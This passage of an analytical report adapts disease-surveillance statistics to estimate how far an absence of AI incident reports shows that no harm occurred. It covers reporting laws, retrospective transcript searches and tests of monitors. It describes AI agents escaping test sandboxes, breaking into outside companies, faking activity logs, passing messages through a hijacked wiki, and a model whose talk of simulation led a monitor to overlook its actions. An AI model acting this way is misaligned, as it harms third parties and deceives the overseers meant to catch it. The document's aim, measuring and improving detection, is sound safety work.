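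In AI, the equivalent of inaccessible territory is use that leaves no record for anyone to examine. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the developer's logs will not cover that use.

How much this matters depends on whether the harm would also occur in monitored use. If private and monitored copies behave alike and people give them similar tasks, the monitored runs are a sample of all runs, and h is close to zero. But some people choose a private copy to remove its safeguards or avoid being watched. A harm that depends on that choice could be common in private use and never appear in a developer's logs. If a developer starts from a prior of 50% and thinks there is a 30% chance that the harm, if present, occurs only in such copies, its confidence that the harm is absent cannot exceed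 77%, even if it examines its own logs perfectly for decades.

The developer could avoid the ceiling by making a narrower claim, such as that no break-in occurs in tests on its own servers. That may be enough for deciding how to run those tests, but it would not justify telling the public that the model never breaks into other people's systems.

### A ceiling set by reintroduction

The second ceiling applies even if surveillance covers everything. Each silent month removes some of the probability of presence, and the chance of reintroduction adds some back. Confidence stops rising when the two amounts are equal. Setting the new odds equal to the old odds in the monthly update, the odds of presence settle at r(1 − s)/(s − r), and the probability of freedom at:

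1 − r(1 − s) / (s(1 − r))

If r is 5% and s is 10%, this is 53%, so after a long silence the analyst thinks the harm is only slightly more likely to be absent than present, whatever the prior. Someone who starts out 95% sure that the harm is absent becomes less sure as the silence continues, and is 69% sure after 12 silent months.

The formula applies only if s is greater than r. Otherwise, the chance that an infection or harm is present grows faster than a lack of reports can reduce it, and the probability of freedom eventually falls towards zero. This assumes that an infection or harm, once introduced, stays until someone detects it.

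| Monthly chance of reintroduction (r) | Ceiling if s = 2% | Ceiling if s = 10% | Ceiling if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | none | 53% | 95% |
| 10% | none | none | 89% |

The Australian study derived this formula for polio. Australia had detected one imported case in the 360 months from 1978 to 2007, which the study converted to an average r of 0.28%. With a mean sensitivity of 8.4%, the ceiling was 96.9%. For a second estimate, the researchers assumed that importations were about 100 times as frequent as the detected ones, because most infected travellers have no symptoms, but that only 1 in 1,000 would lead to lasting spread. This lowered r to about 0.06% and raised the ceiling to 99.4%. For Nigeria, with r at 0.1% and s at around 9%, the ceiling would be about 99%, so the 98.2% reached by August 2020 was already close to the most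 this surveillance could support.

The result can depend strongly on r, as studies of animal disease show. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* analysed 22 years of surveillance in an island population with no sign of the bacterium. At a design prevalence of 1%, the average probability of freedom was 96.5% if the yearly chance of introduction was 1%, but 38.9% if it was 20%. At a design prevalence of 5%, the figures were 99.9% and 96.7%.

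r is often a guess. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a virus of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, began with yearly values of 1% and 5%. The disease then returned to Georgia in March 2024, eight years after its previous outbreak, an interval that by itself would suggest a rate above 10%.

The formula also shows how sensitive surveillance must be. To keep the ceiling at 95% or higher, s must be at least r/(0.05 + 0.95r). *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, guidance on a fatal brain disease of deer, requires, among other things, a long-run probability of 95%. If the disease is likely to enter an area once in 50 years, the yearly chance r is 2%, and surveillance needs a sensitivity of at least 29% a year.

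For AI, the natural period is the time between model releases, so s is the chance of at least one report before the next release if the harm is present. The earlier illustrative case, with a release every 10 million runs and a ceiling of about 80%, fits the formula when r is 20% per release and s is 55%.

If releases come twice as often and each still has a 20% chance of introducing the harm, s falls to 33% and the ceiling to 49%. If they come four times as often, s falls to 18%, which is less than r, and an absence of reports builds no lasting confidence. A company that releases models more often therefore has to examine more runs per month to stay equally confident, unless it can lower r.

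The two ceilings are worse in combination, because a harm that enters unmonitored use and stays there will never be detected. Suppose q is 0.5, h is 10%, and monitored use has a sensitivity of 10% a month. Suppose also that the harm has a 1% chance of being introduced each month, and that a tenth of introductions go only into unmonitored use. The probability of freedom peaks at about 77% after three years without a report, then falls to about 60% after ten.

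## Incidents that are noticed but not reported

In the illustrative case of a company that tests its models' hacking skills, reviewers recognised 8% of break-ins, and the company reported all the break-ins they recognised. Real companies may report only some of the incidents they recognise. A recognised incident reaches a public register only if it fits the definition of a reportable incident, the responsible company files a report, and the report becomes public.

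If a quarter of recognised break-ins pass all three steps, the detection probability p falls from 8% to 2%. With an average of two break-ins a month, monthly sensitivity falls from 14.8% to 3.9%. After 24 months without a report, a 50% prior probability of freedom from the harm rises to 72.3% instead of 97.9%.

The same absence of reports means different things to different observers. Suppose half of the recognised break-ins fit the definition, the company reports 80% of those, and five in eight of the reports become public. The public then learns of a quarter of the recognised break-ins, again.

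| Who has seen nothing for 24 months | p | Monthly sensitivity | Probability of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reviewers | 8% | 14.8% | 97.9% |
| The agency that receives the reports | 3.2% | 6.2% | 82.3% |
| The public | 2% | 3.9% | 72.3% |

The company could close this gap by stating openly that its reviewers had recognised no break-ins, if people believed it. Polio certifiers already expect clinics to make such statements.

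### Press reports compared with a mandatory register

The best measurement of what a press-based incident database misses comes from self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database. Companies reported at least one collision to the state in every month, but the database had no self-driving incident in 54% of the months.

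The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Late press coverage does not explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to assign every month to one of their six phases. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. The phases could not match in 46 of the months, because the database was empty then and the state's register never was. In the other 39 months they matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

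The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. If 46 of those 74 months were empty, the share of empty months is 62%. The paper also says the register recorded between 0 and 22 collisions a month, which conflicts with its statement that every month had at least one.

The two sources also cover different events. The register lists collisions during testing in California, whether or not they were newsworthy. The database depends on press coverage and includes some incidents outside California, as well as incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human driver. The 54% is therefore the share of months with known self-driving car collisions in which the database stayed empty, not the share of collisions that the press missed. This means the database's monthly sensitivity was at most about 46%.

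Even that depended on collisions being frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that collisions averaged ten a month and each had the same independent chance of reaching the database. A monthly sensitivity of 46% would then mean that about 6% of collisions reached it. If a rarer harm averaged one incident a month, with the same 6% chance of reaching the database, there would be no reports of it in 94% of months.

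Entries can also arrive late. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, so the most recent six months of an empty register should count for less than earlier months. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

Companies contribute very little to the public record themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents from three public databases with the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. All 1,901 were already public, so this figure doesn't measure how many others stayed secret, but it suggests that an incident visible only to the developer is unlikely to enter a public database.

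The chance of disclosure also varies with the type of harm. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the supply of reliable information. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the reporting rate for one type of harm applies to another.

Other industries have achieved much higher reporting rates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. If 91% of recognised break-ins became public in the illustrative case, the probability of freedom after 24 silent months would be 97.1%, almost as high as the company's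 own figure.

### What the American laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law (text available from Counsel Stack) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

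The California law counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and three of them require harm to have occurred. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third kind is a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

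The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this, but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. But an event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside all three. The three laws therefore produce something close to a single stream of reports, and zero reports under all of them are not three independent pieces of evidence.

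At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Bailey (2026) concluded in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the intrusion would not have triggered a report in New York or Illinois either.

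Commentators disagree about which part of the definition excludes the intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points to the exception for evaluations. Arnold and Llerena think this exception arguably does not apply, since the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the hardest requirement to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

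In July they were also unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Outside investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is further evidence of deception but does not show whether there was a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to answer such questions before it knows whether to file a report, even though reports are meant to give the government the information needed to answer them.

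An incident can also fall outside the law's scope because of the model involved. In the hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one of the models in her company's security incidents was not a frontier model. LawAI notes that public information does not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was above the computing threshold.

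Most break-ins by models under test may therefore have almost no chance of producing a mandatory report in these states. California could truthfully announce that it had received no reports of critical safety incidents even though the Hugging Face intrusion was public knowledge. The absence of reports would be evidence about deaths and billion-dollar disasters, but not about break-ins.

### What the European law covers

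Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

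LawAI points out that "property" here appears to mean physical objects, so a literal reading would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission's guidelines and its voluntary code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither binds companies or courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally and has never put on the EU market.

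OpenAI's reporting in Europe reflects this uncertainty. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but not about a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

In a fourth incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. The timing matters for estimating p because a company's reports add nothing to the chance of detection if it files them only after journalists or researchers have exposed an incident.

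These four cases cannot be used to estimate a reporting rate, because the sample includes only incidents that somebody made public. Two of the four were reported, but the share of all recognised incidents that are reported could be much lower.

### Whether anyone has published a count

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published the number of reports it has received under any of these laws. California's public page for filing reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no figures. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

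The first figures may come from an annual summary that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor from January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the summary will be anonymised and aggregated. It will also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, but the agency only has to review reports from developers. The summary covers incidents that the agency has reviewed, so it could show zero even if a victim had reported one. Under SB 53, a developer must report each critical safety incident but, unlike a polio clinic, does not have to report having had none. Cal OES therefore cannot tell a company with no incidents from one that is ignoring the law.

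Anonymity also makes it harder to measure the reporting rate. The obvious method would be to list incidents known from other sources, such as victims' disclosures, and check how many the developers had reported. Only someone with access to the confidential reports could match the individual incidents. Cal OES could publish the result as a single percentage without identifying any company.

### How changes to the law would affect a silence

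California's rules may soon change. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety recommendations. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among them and gives a deadline of 16 November. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

LawAI recommends requiring reports of several kinds of event even if they cause no harm, including a model escaping its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. It also recommends requiring reports of near misses and covering all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

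In the illustrative case, suppose the definition were widened so that every recognised break-in became reportable, and the company still reported 80% of them. The agency's probability of freedom after 24 months without a report would rise from 82.3% to 95.6%. The public's figure would rise from 72.3% to 87.2%, remaining lower than the agency's because three in eight reports would still be confidential. Publishing basic facts about every report would raise the public's figure to match the agency's.

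An analyst also has to use a different s for the months before and after a change in the definition, because better rules don't make earlier months without reports stronger evidence. If the first reports arrive soon after the change, companies may have just started reporting a harm that already existed.

### Reasons for companies to report

A company might report an incident because the law requires it to. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that all three state laws provide for civil penalties. But these penalties deter silence only if somebody else might reveal the incident. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. Once an outsider knows about an intrusion, a developer that keeps quiet risks the embarrassment of being found out. That risk is much smaller if an agent breaks into a system and the owner never notices.

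Companies have also disclosed incidents that American law probably did not require them to report. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and announced the break-ins it found. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These examples suggest that developers do not always hide bad news, but two companies' behaviour under intense public attention is weak evidence about other companies or quieter times.

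Rules can make reporting less risky for companies. In the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. LawAI suggests going further by protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do.

### Reasons for companies to stay silent

A company that discloses an incident can face trouble it would have avoided by staying silent. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting remains largely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

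Wei and Heim found a similar conflict in their review of nine safety-critical industries. A reporting system can rarely both help an industry learn from its mistakes and help a regulator punish those responsible, because the threat of fines discourages people from volunteering information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

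A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Under SB 53, the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never examines its logs has nothing to report. LawAI therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without one, stricter reporting rules might not raise p. In the illustrative case, if a new law doubled the share of recognised break-ins that become public from 25% to 50%, but the company responded by examining 10% of its records instead of 20%, p would stay at 2%.

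Employees can sometimes report incidents that their company will not. SB 53 includes protections for whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. Whistleblowers' reports to the state are also exempt from the public records law, so the public may not learn of incidents that officials know about. Employees can only report incidents that somebody inside the company has recognised.

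It seems reasonable to expect reports of incidents that a victim or a journalist could expose, but much less so for incidents that only the developer can see. Silence is especially hard to interpret when a company has never disclosed anything. In July 2026, KQED noted that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might also have had them. By September, Meta had publicised unauthorised access by its own systems.

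### When nobody knows the reporting rate

The reporting calculations so far have assumed that the reporting rate is known. As with the earlier steps of detection, uncertainty about the rate makes zero reports weaker evidence that no incidents occurred, even if the average rate stays the same.

Suppose an analyst is certain that monthly sensitivity is 10%. With a prior of 50%, the probability of freedom after 24 silent months is 92.6%. Now suppose the company may have a policy of never reporting. The analyst thinks that s is equally likely to be 20%, if the company reports, or zero, if it does not. The average is still 10%, but the chance of 24 silent months with the harm present is now:

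0.5 × 0.8²⁴ + 0.5 × 1 = 50.2%

The probability of freedom is therefore only 66.6%. A longer period without reports would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 66.7%. A policy of never reporting has the same effect as the single fault considered earlier, which hides every incident.

The silence also raises the probability that the company never reports from 50% to 66.6%, because a company that never reports was certain to be silent, whereas one that does report might have had an incident to disclose. If the harm is present, the probability that the company never reports is 99.5%.

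The share of recognised break-ins that become public may lie anywhere between none and all. The next table compares three beliefs about this share, each with an average of 25%, for the illustrative case in which the company recognises 8% of break-ins.

| Belief about the share that becomes public | Probability of freedom after 24 silent months | After ten silent years |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 25% | 72.3% | 99.2% |
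| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 50% | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| It is 100% with a probability of 25%, and otherwise 0% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

After two years, the first two beliefs give similar answers. After ten years, the first leaves less than a 1% chance that the harm is present, while the second leaves more than 9%. Most of the second figure comes from the possibility that the share is very close to zero. An analyst therefore needs to consider how likely it is that almost nothing gets reported.

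A second route to disclosure can reduce this doubt even if it is weak, as long as it does not depend on the company's decision. In the earlier example, the company either reports with a monthly sensitivity of 20% or never reports. Suppose that victims or whistleblowers would independently reveal a break-in in 3% of months if the harm were present. Adding this route raises the probability of freedom after 24 silent months from 66.6% to 80.5%. Without this route, raising the company's monthly sensitivity to 100% in the case where it does report would increase the probability only to 66.7%.

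Reports of other incidents can also help, much as reports of non-polio paralysis show that a district is still looking for polio. If an AI company regularly discloses minor security failures that nobody else could have discovered, it probably does not have a policy of hiding everything. Ruling out such a policy would raise the probability of freedom in the example from 66.6% to 99.5%.

This figure would be too high if the company reported selectively. A company knows what happened before it decides whether to report, so it may disclose small failures while concealing a break-in that could lead to a lawsuit. Health workers cannot send in only the harmless cases when testing for polio, because the laboratory tests stool samples from paralysed children before anyone knows which of them have the disease. A company's minor reports are better evidence if it does not control what is published, for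 example because an outside auditor reads the same logs and can publish what it finds.

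## Searching for missed incidents

In 2013, tests of Israel's sewage showed that type 1 poliovirus was spreading in the country. It had paralysed nobody, so clinics were correct in reporting no polio cases. As Kalkowska and colleagues point out, finding the virus in sewage gave Israel a chance to vaccinate before any child fell ill.

A clinic can detect a virus only if a patient comes in, while a sewage laboratory searches for it. If the laboratory finds nothing, an analyst still knows how many samples it tested, where they came from and roughly how often the test detects the virus when it is present.

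The closest equivalent for AI is a *retrospective review*, a search of stored records for incidents that nobody noticed when they happened. Such a review can cover a longer period than a sewage test, which only detects virus shed around the time of sampling. A stored transcript can reveal a break-in from months earlier. In the summer of 2026, several organisations carried out retrospective reviews and found unreported incidents.

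### One intrusion and the search that followed

OpenAI's agents intruded on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI, on 19 July its staff responded to an alert about a separate attack by agents on its own infrastructure. Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, when credentials found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July.

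OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI shut that server down and resumed its hacking tests two days later. It has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. People had examined some of the records, so the failure was mainly in recognizing what they showed.

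For an outside review of the intrusion, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and did not set out to find other incidents, so their report is strong evidence about that week but little evidence of how many other incidents there were.

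Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For this search, it looked through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

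By the next day, Anthropic had found the first three of its four known break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company managed to contact had not noticed anything. Waiting for victims to complain would therefore not have revealed those two cases by late July.

In August, Anthropic's staff discovered the fourth, from January, when they were collecting transcripts to share with METR and found the set that the July search had missed.

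Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web covered the results when Anthropic published them in September.

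A chart of these incidents by publication date would show none in the first half of 2026 and a burst from July, even though the incidents began in January. Polio surveillance produces a similar distortion. Kalkowska and colleagues note that detection usually improves after the first case in an outbreak, because health workers search harder, and may decline again as time passes without another case. We therefore can't tell from the burst of AI reports whether break-ins had become more common.

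### Which other organisations looked

The four Anthropic incidents came from tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills for several developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test.

Meta followed on 6 August, confirming to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular attributed the case to the fault Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

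Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the cases at several customers to a single test scenario and does not count the later disclosures as materially separate incidents. This is reasonable for counting faults to repair, but a developer asking whether its own models have broken into anything needs a separate count. For estimating detection, the three developers' disclosures are not independent pieces of evidence, because the cases share a cause.

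Following a known fault from one customer to the next resembles contact testing in polio surveillance. When a paralysed child's stool samples are inadequate, health workers in some places test at least five of the child's contacts. This finds related infections efficiently, but it gives little information about places with no known link to the child.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case without help from Irregular. On 28 July, its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test involved. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the agents' most serious attempts to harm outsiders failed. The case belongs in the harm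 class only if an attempted break-in counts as harm. AISI also began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes another case, in which a model reached the internet during a hacking test and downloaded the answers. The model didn't hack anyone, so the case should be listed in a register of containment failures but not in a register of break-ins.

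OpenAI has also searched beyond the Hugging Face intrusion. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used outsiders' accounts on four other services during the intrusion and a few more accounts during other tests. It had found nothing else as severe. The update does not give the number of runs OpenAI searched, so this finding is harder to interpret than Anthropic's.

Google does not appear to have published a comparable review. The same was true of Meta until 6 August, and Meta turned out to have had an incident. A developer that has published nothing may have searched and found nothing, searched and kept the result private, or not searched.

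The value of a search depends on its sensitivity. Suppose a developer's review would have an 80% chance of finding a past break-in if one had happened, and it finds nothing. The odds of a past break-in fall to a fifth of what they were, so a 50% probability of no past break-in rises to 83%. With a monthly sensitivity of 5%, the odds would take more than 31 months without a report to fall as much.

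A review can also reduce the expected number of missed incidents, which waiting cannot do. In the earlier example with a known rate of two incidents a month, that number was 45.6 after 24 months without a report. A review that finds 90% of those incidents would reduce it to about 4.6.

### How many incidents the searches could have missed

Anthropic's largest scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. If the scan has an independent chance d of finding each incident, the chance of finding all four is d⁴, which equals 5% when d is about 0.47. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the scan finds more than about 47% of such incidents. This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to zero misses in four attempts.

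At a sensitivity of 47%, finding four incidents would suggest a total of eight or nine, with four or five still undetected. The true sensitivity may be below even this limit, because Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the scan, and all four came from one partner's tests. A scan that detects break-ins in those tests might perform worse on incidents that look different.

The July search missed the January incident because it did not cover the right transcripts. Widening the search to 481 million transcripts addressed this problem but did not show that the reviewer would recognise an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

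*Capture–recapture* is a standard way to estimate how many cases two searches have both missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make another catch. If half of the later catch carries marks, the original catch was probably about half of the population. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is:

n₁ × n₂ / m

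The July review found three incidents, and the largest scan found those three and one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that the two searches together missed none.

This result offers limited reassurance, because the estimate equals n₂ whenever a later search finds everything that an earlier one found (m = n₁). The formula would have given a total of four whether the scan was excellent or could recognise only one kind of incident.

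Capture–recapture assumes that finding an incident in one search does not make it more likely to turn up in the other. Suppose there are 20 incidents, ten easy to find and ten hard. Each search has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each search finds ten incidents, and 8.2 appear in both. The formula then gives a total of about 12. Together, the searches find an average of 11.8 different incidents, so an analyst would conclude that almost none were missing, when about eight were. The Agent Incident Registry does not estimate missing events from its duplicate records because of similar problems.

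Anthropic's two searches could easily have missed the same incidents, because both relied on AI to review the transcripts and both looked for runs in which a model had reached the internet. Both could have missed a break-in that happened by some other route or left no usable transcript.

### Testing a search with known and planted cases

Anthropic also tested some of its monitoring systems on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. One system, which reviews transcripts after a run, would probably have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permissible. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

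The monitor would have caught the other two incidents, but one of them only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A monitor like this is most likely to miss break-ins by models that do not recognise, or do not mention, what they are doing. Three known incidents are also too few to estimate its overall sensitivity well. With two of the three caught, the lower 95% confidence limit is 14%.

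A search must also avoid flagging too many harmless tests. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which block dangerous requests in its products, flagged all three incidents almost immediately. They were probably reacting to the instructions, which described an attack exercise, so they would also flag ordinary hacking tests. Irregular has reported the same difficulty with existing monitoring tools. In its tests, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

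When incidents are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms, and someone would have to check all of them to find the six real cases. If those checks are hasty, the search loses much of the detector's sensitivity.

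Planted test cases would give a better measure of sensitivity than a handful of known incidents. Staff outside the search add transcripts of artificial break-ins to the stored records without telling the reviewers which ones are artificial. After the search, the same staff count how many the reviewers found and remove the planted transcripts so that nobody mistakes them for real incidents. The share found is an estimate of sensitivity, and its precision depends on how many cases were planted.

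| Planted cases, all found | Sensitivity is at least (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

An AI developer can use planted cases to check its incident detection, much as polio programs use cases of non-polio paralysis to check their surveillance. It can create as many planted cases as it likes, without waiting for real ones.

If staff plant the cases only in the transcripts that reviewers plan to search, the exercise measures how well reviewers recognize incidents, but it cannot show that the search plan omits a whole set of records, as Anthropic's plan did in July. To test coverage, staff would have to run the artificial break-ins through the company's normal testing systems, inside a sealed copy of the internet, and let the usual software store the transcripts.

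The planted cases must also resemble the real incidents that reviewers are likely to miss. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulated environments and ran Claude Mythos 5 in them 150 times. In 82% of the runs, the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Transcripts of those runs could serve as test cases, as could runs by a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat.

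These runs would be imperfect substitutes for real incidents. Mythos 5 correctly believed that at least part of its environment was fake, while in the real incident that belief was wrong. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. If this makes the harmful actions more obvious than in a real incident, reviewers will find a larger share of the planted cases than of real ones, and the company will overestimate the search's sensitivity. Creating cases with several methods, and reporting the share found for each, would at least show whether some kinds are harder to find.

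Suppose reviewers find 45 of 60 planted cases and no real incident. Their sensitivity is about 75%, so the chance of missing a single real incident is about 25%. If there were three real incidents, and the reviewers had the same independent chance of finding each, the chance of missing all three would be about 1.6%. The search would therefore be strong evidence against several incidents but much weaker evidence against exactly one.

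### What the model would have said on 1 July

With these discoveries, the silence calculation can be tested on a case whose answer is now known. The calculation requires a class of harm with no public reports by 1 July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive called the later intrusion into his company "possibly the first of its kind", so there may have been earlier cases elsewhere. A narrower class, in which a Claude model breaks into an outside system during one of Anthropic's hacking tests, avoids this doubt because Anthropic itself did not learn of such a case until late July.

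Suppose an analyst on 1 July had reviewed January through June, six months with no reports, using a prior q of 0.5. The result would have depended on the assumed monthly sensitivity s.

| Assumed monthly sensitivity (s) | Chance of six silent months if the harm is present | Probability that the harm is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 58% |
| 20% | 26% | 79% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |

The harm had been present since January. The analyst would have given this a 42% probability with s at 5%, but less than 2% with s at 50%, which would have been confidently wrong. Both estimates use the same formula and the same absence of reports, so they differ only because of the assumption about surveillance.

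One wrong answer doesn't prove that the 50% assumption was unreasonable, but the timing of the known incidents also counts against it. Between two and four of them had happened by the end of June, since one dates from January and the earliest of the others from April. If break-ins occurred at random, averaging two in six months, even perfect detection would have given a monthly sensitivity of only 28%. With four in six months, it would have been 49%. Sensitivity could therefore have reached 50% only if Anthropic noticed practically every incident, and it was generally reviewing only a sample of transcripts.

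An analyst on 1 July could not have known how often break-ins occurred, but could have asked Anthropic what share of transcripts it reviewed and whether anyone had tested the reviewers on a known break-in. Without good answers, the analyst could have justified only a low value of s.

Ordinary monitoring missed all four known incidents. By the same calculation as before, this shows with 95% confidence only that its chance of catching each one was below 53%. Four incidents are too few to estimate the detection probability precisely, whether a search finds all of them or none.

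The calculation could still have helped to decide whether to search. Suppose that a review of stored transcripts had a 75% chance of finding a break-in if the harm was present. An analyst who put the probability of presence at 42% would have given the review a 32% chance of finding something. An analyst who assumed that s was 50% would have put that chance at about 1% and might have advised against the expense. Overestimating sensitivity therefore produces false confidence and also discourages the search that could correct it.

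### Looking for reports on social media

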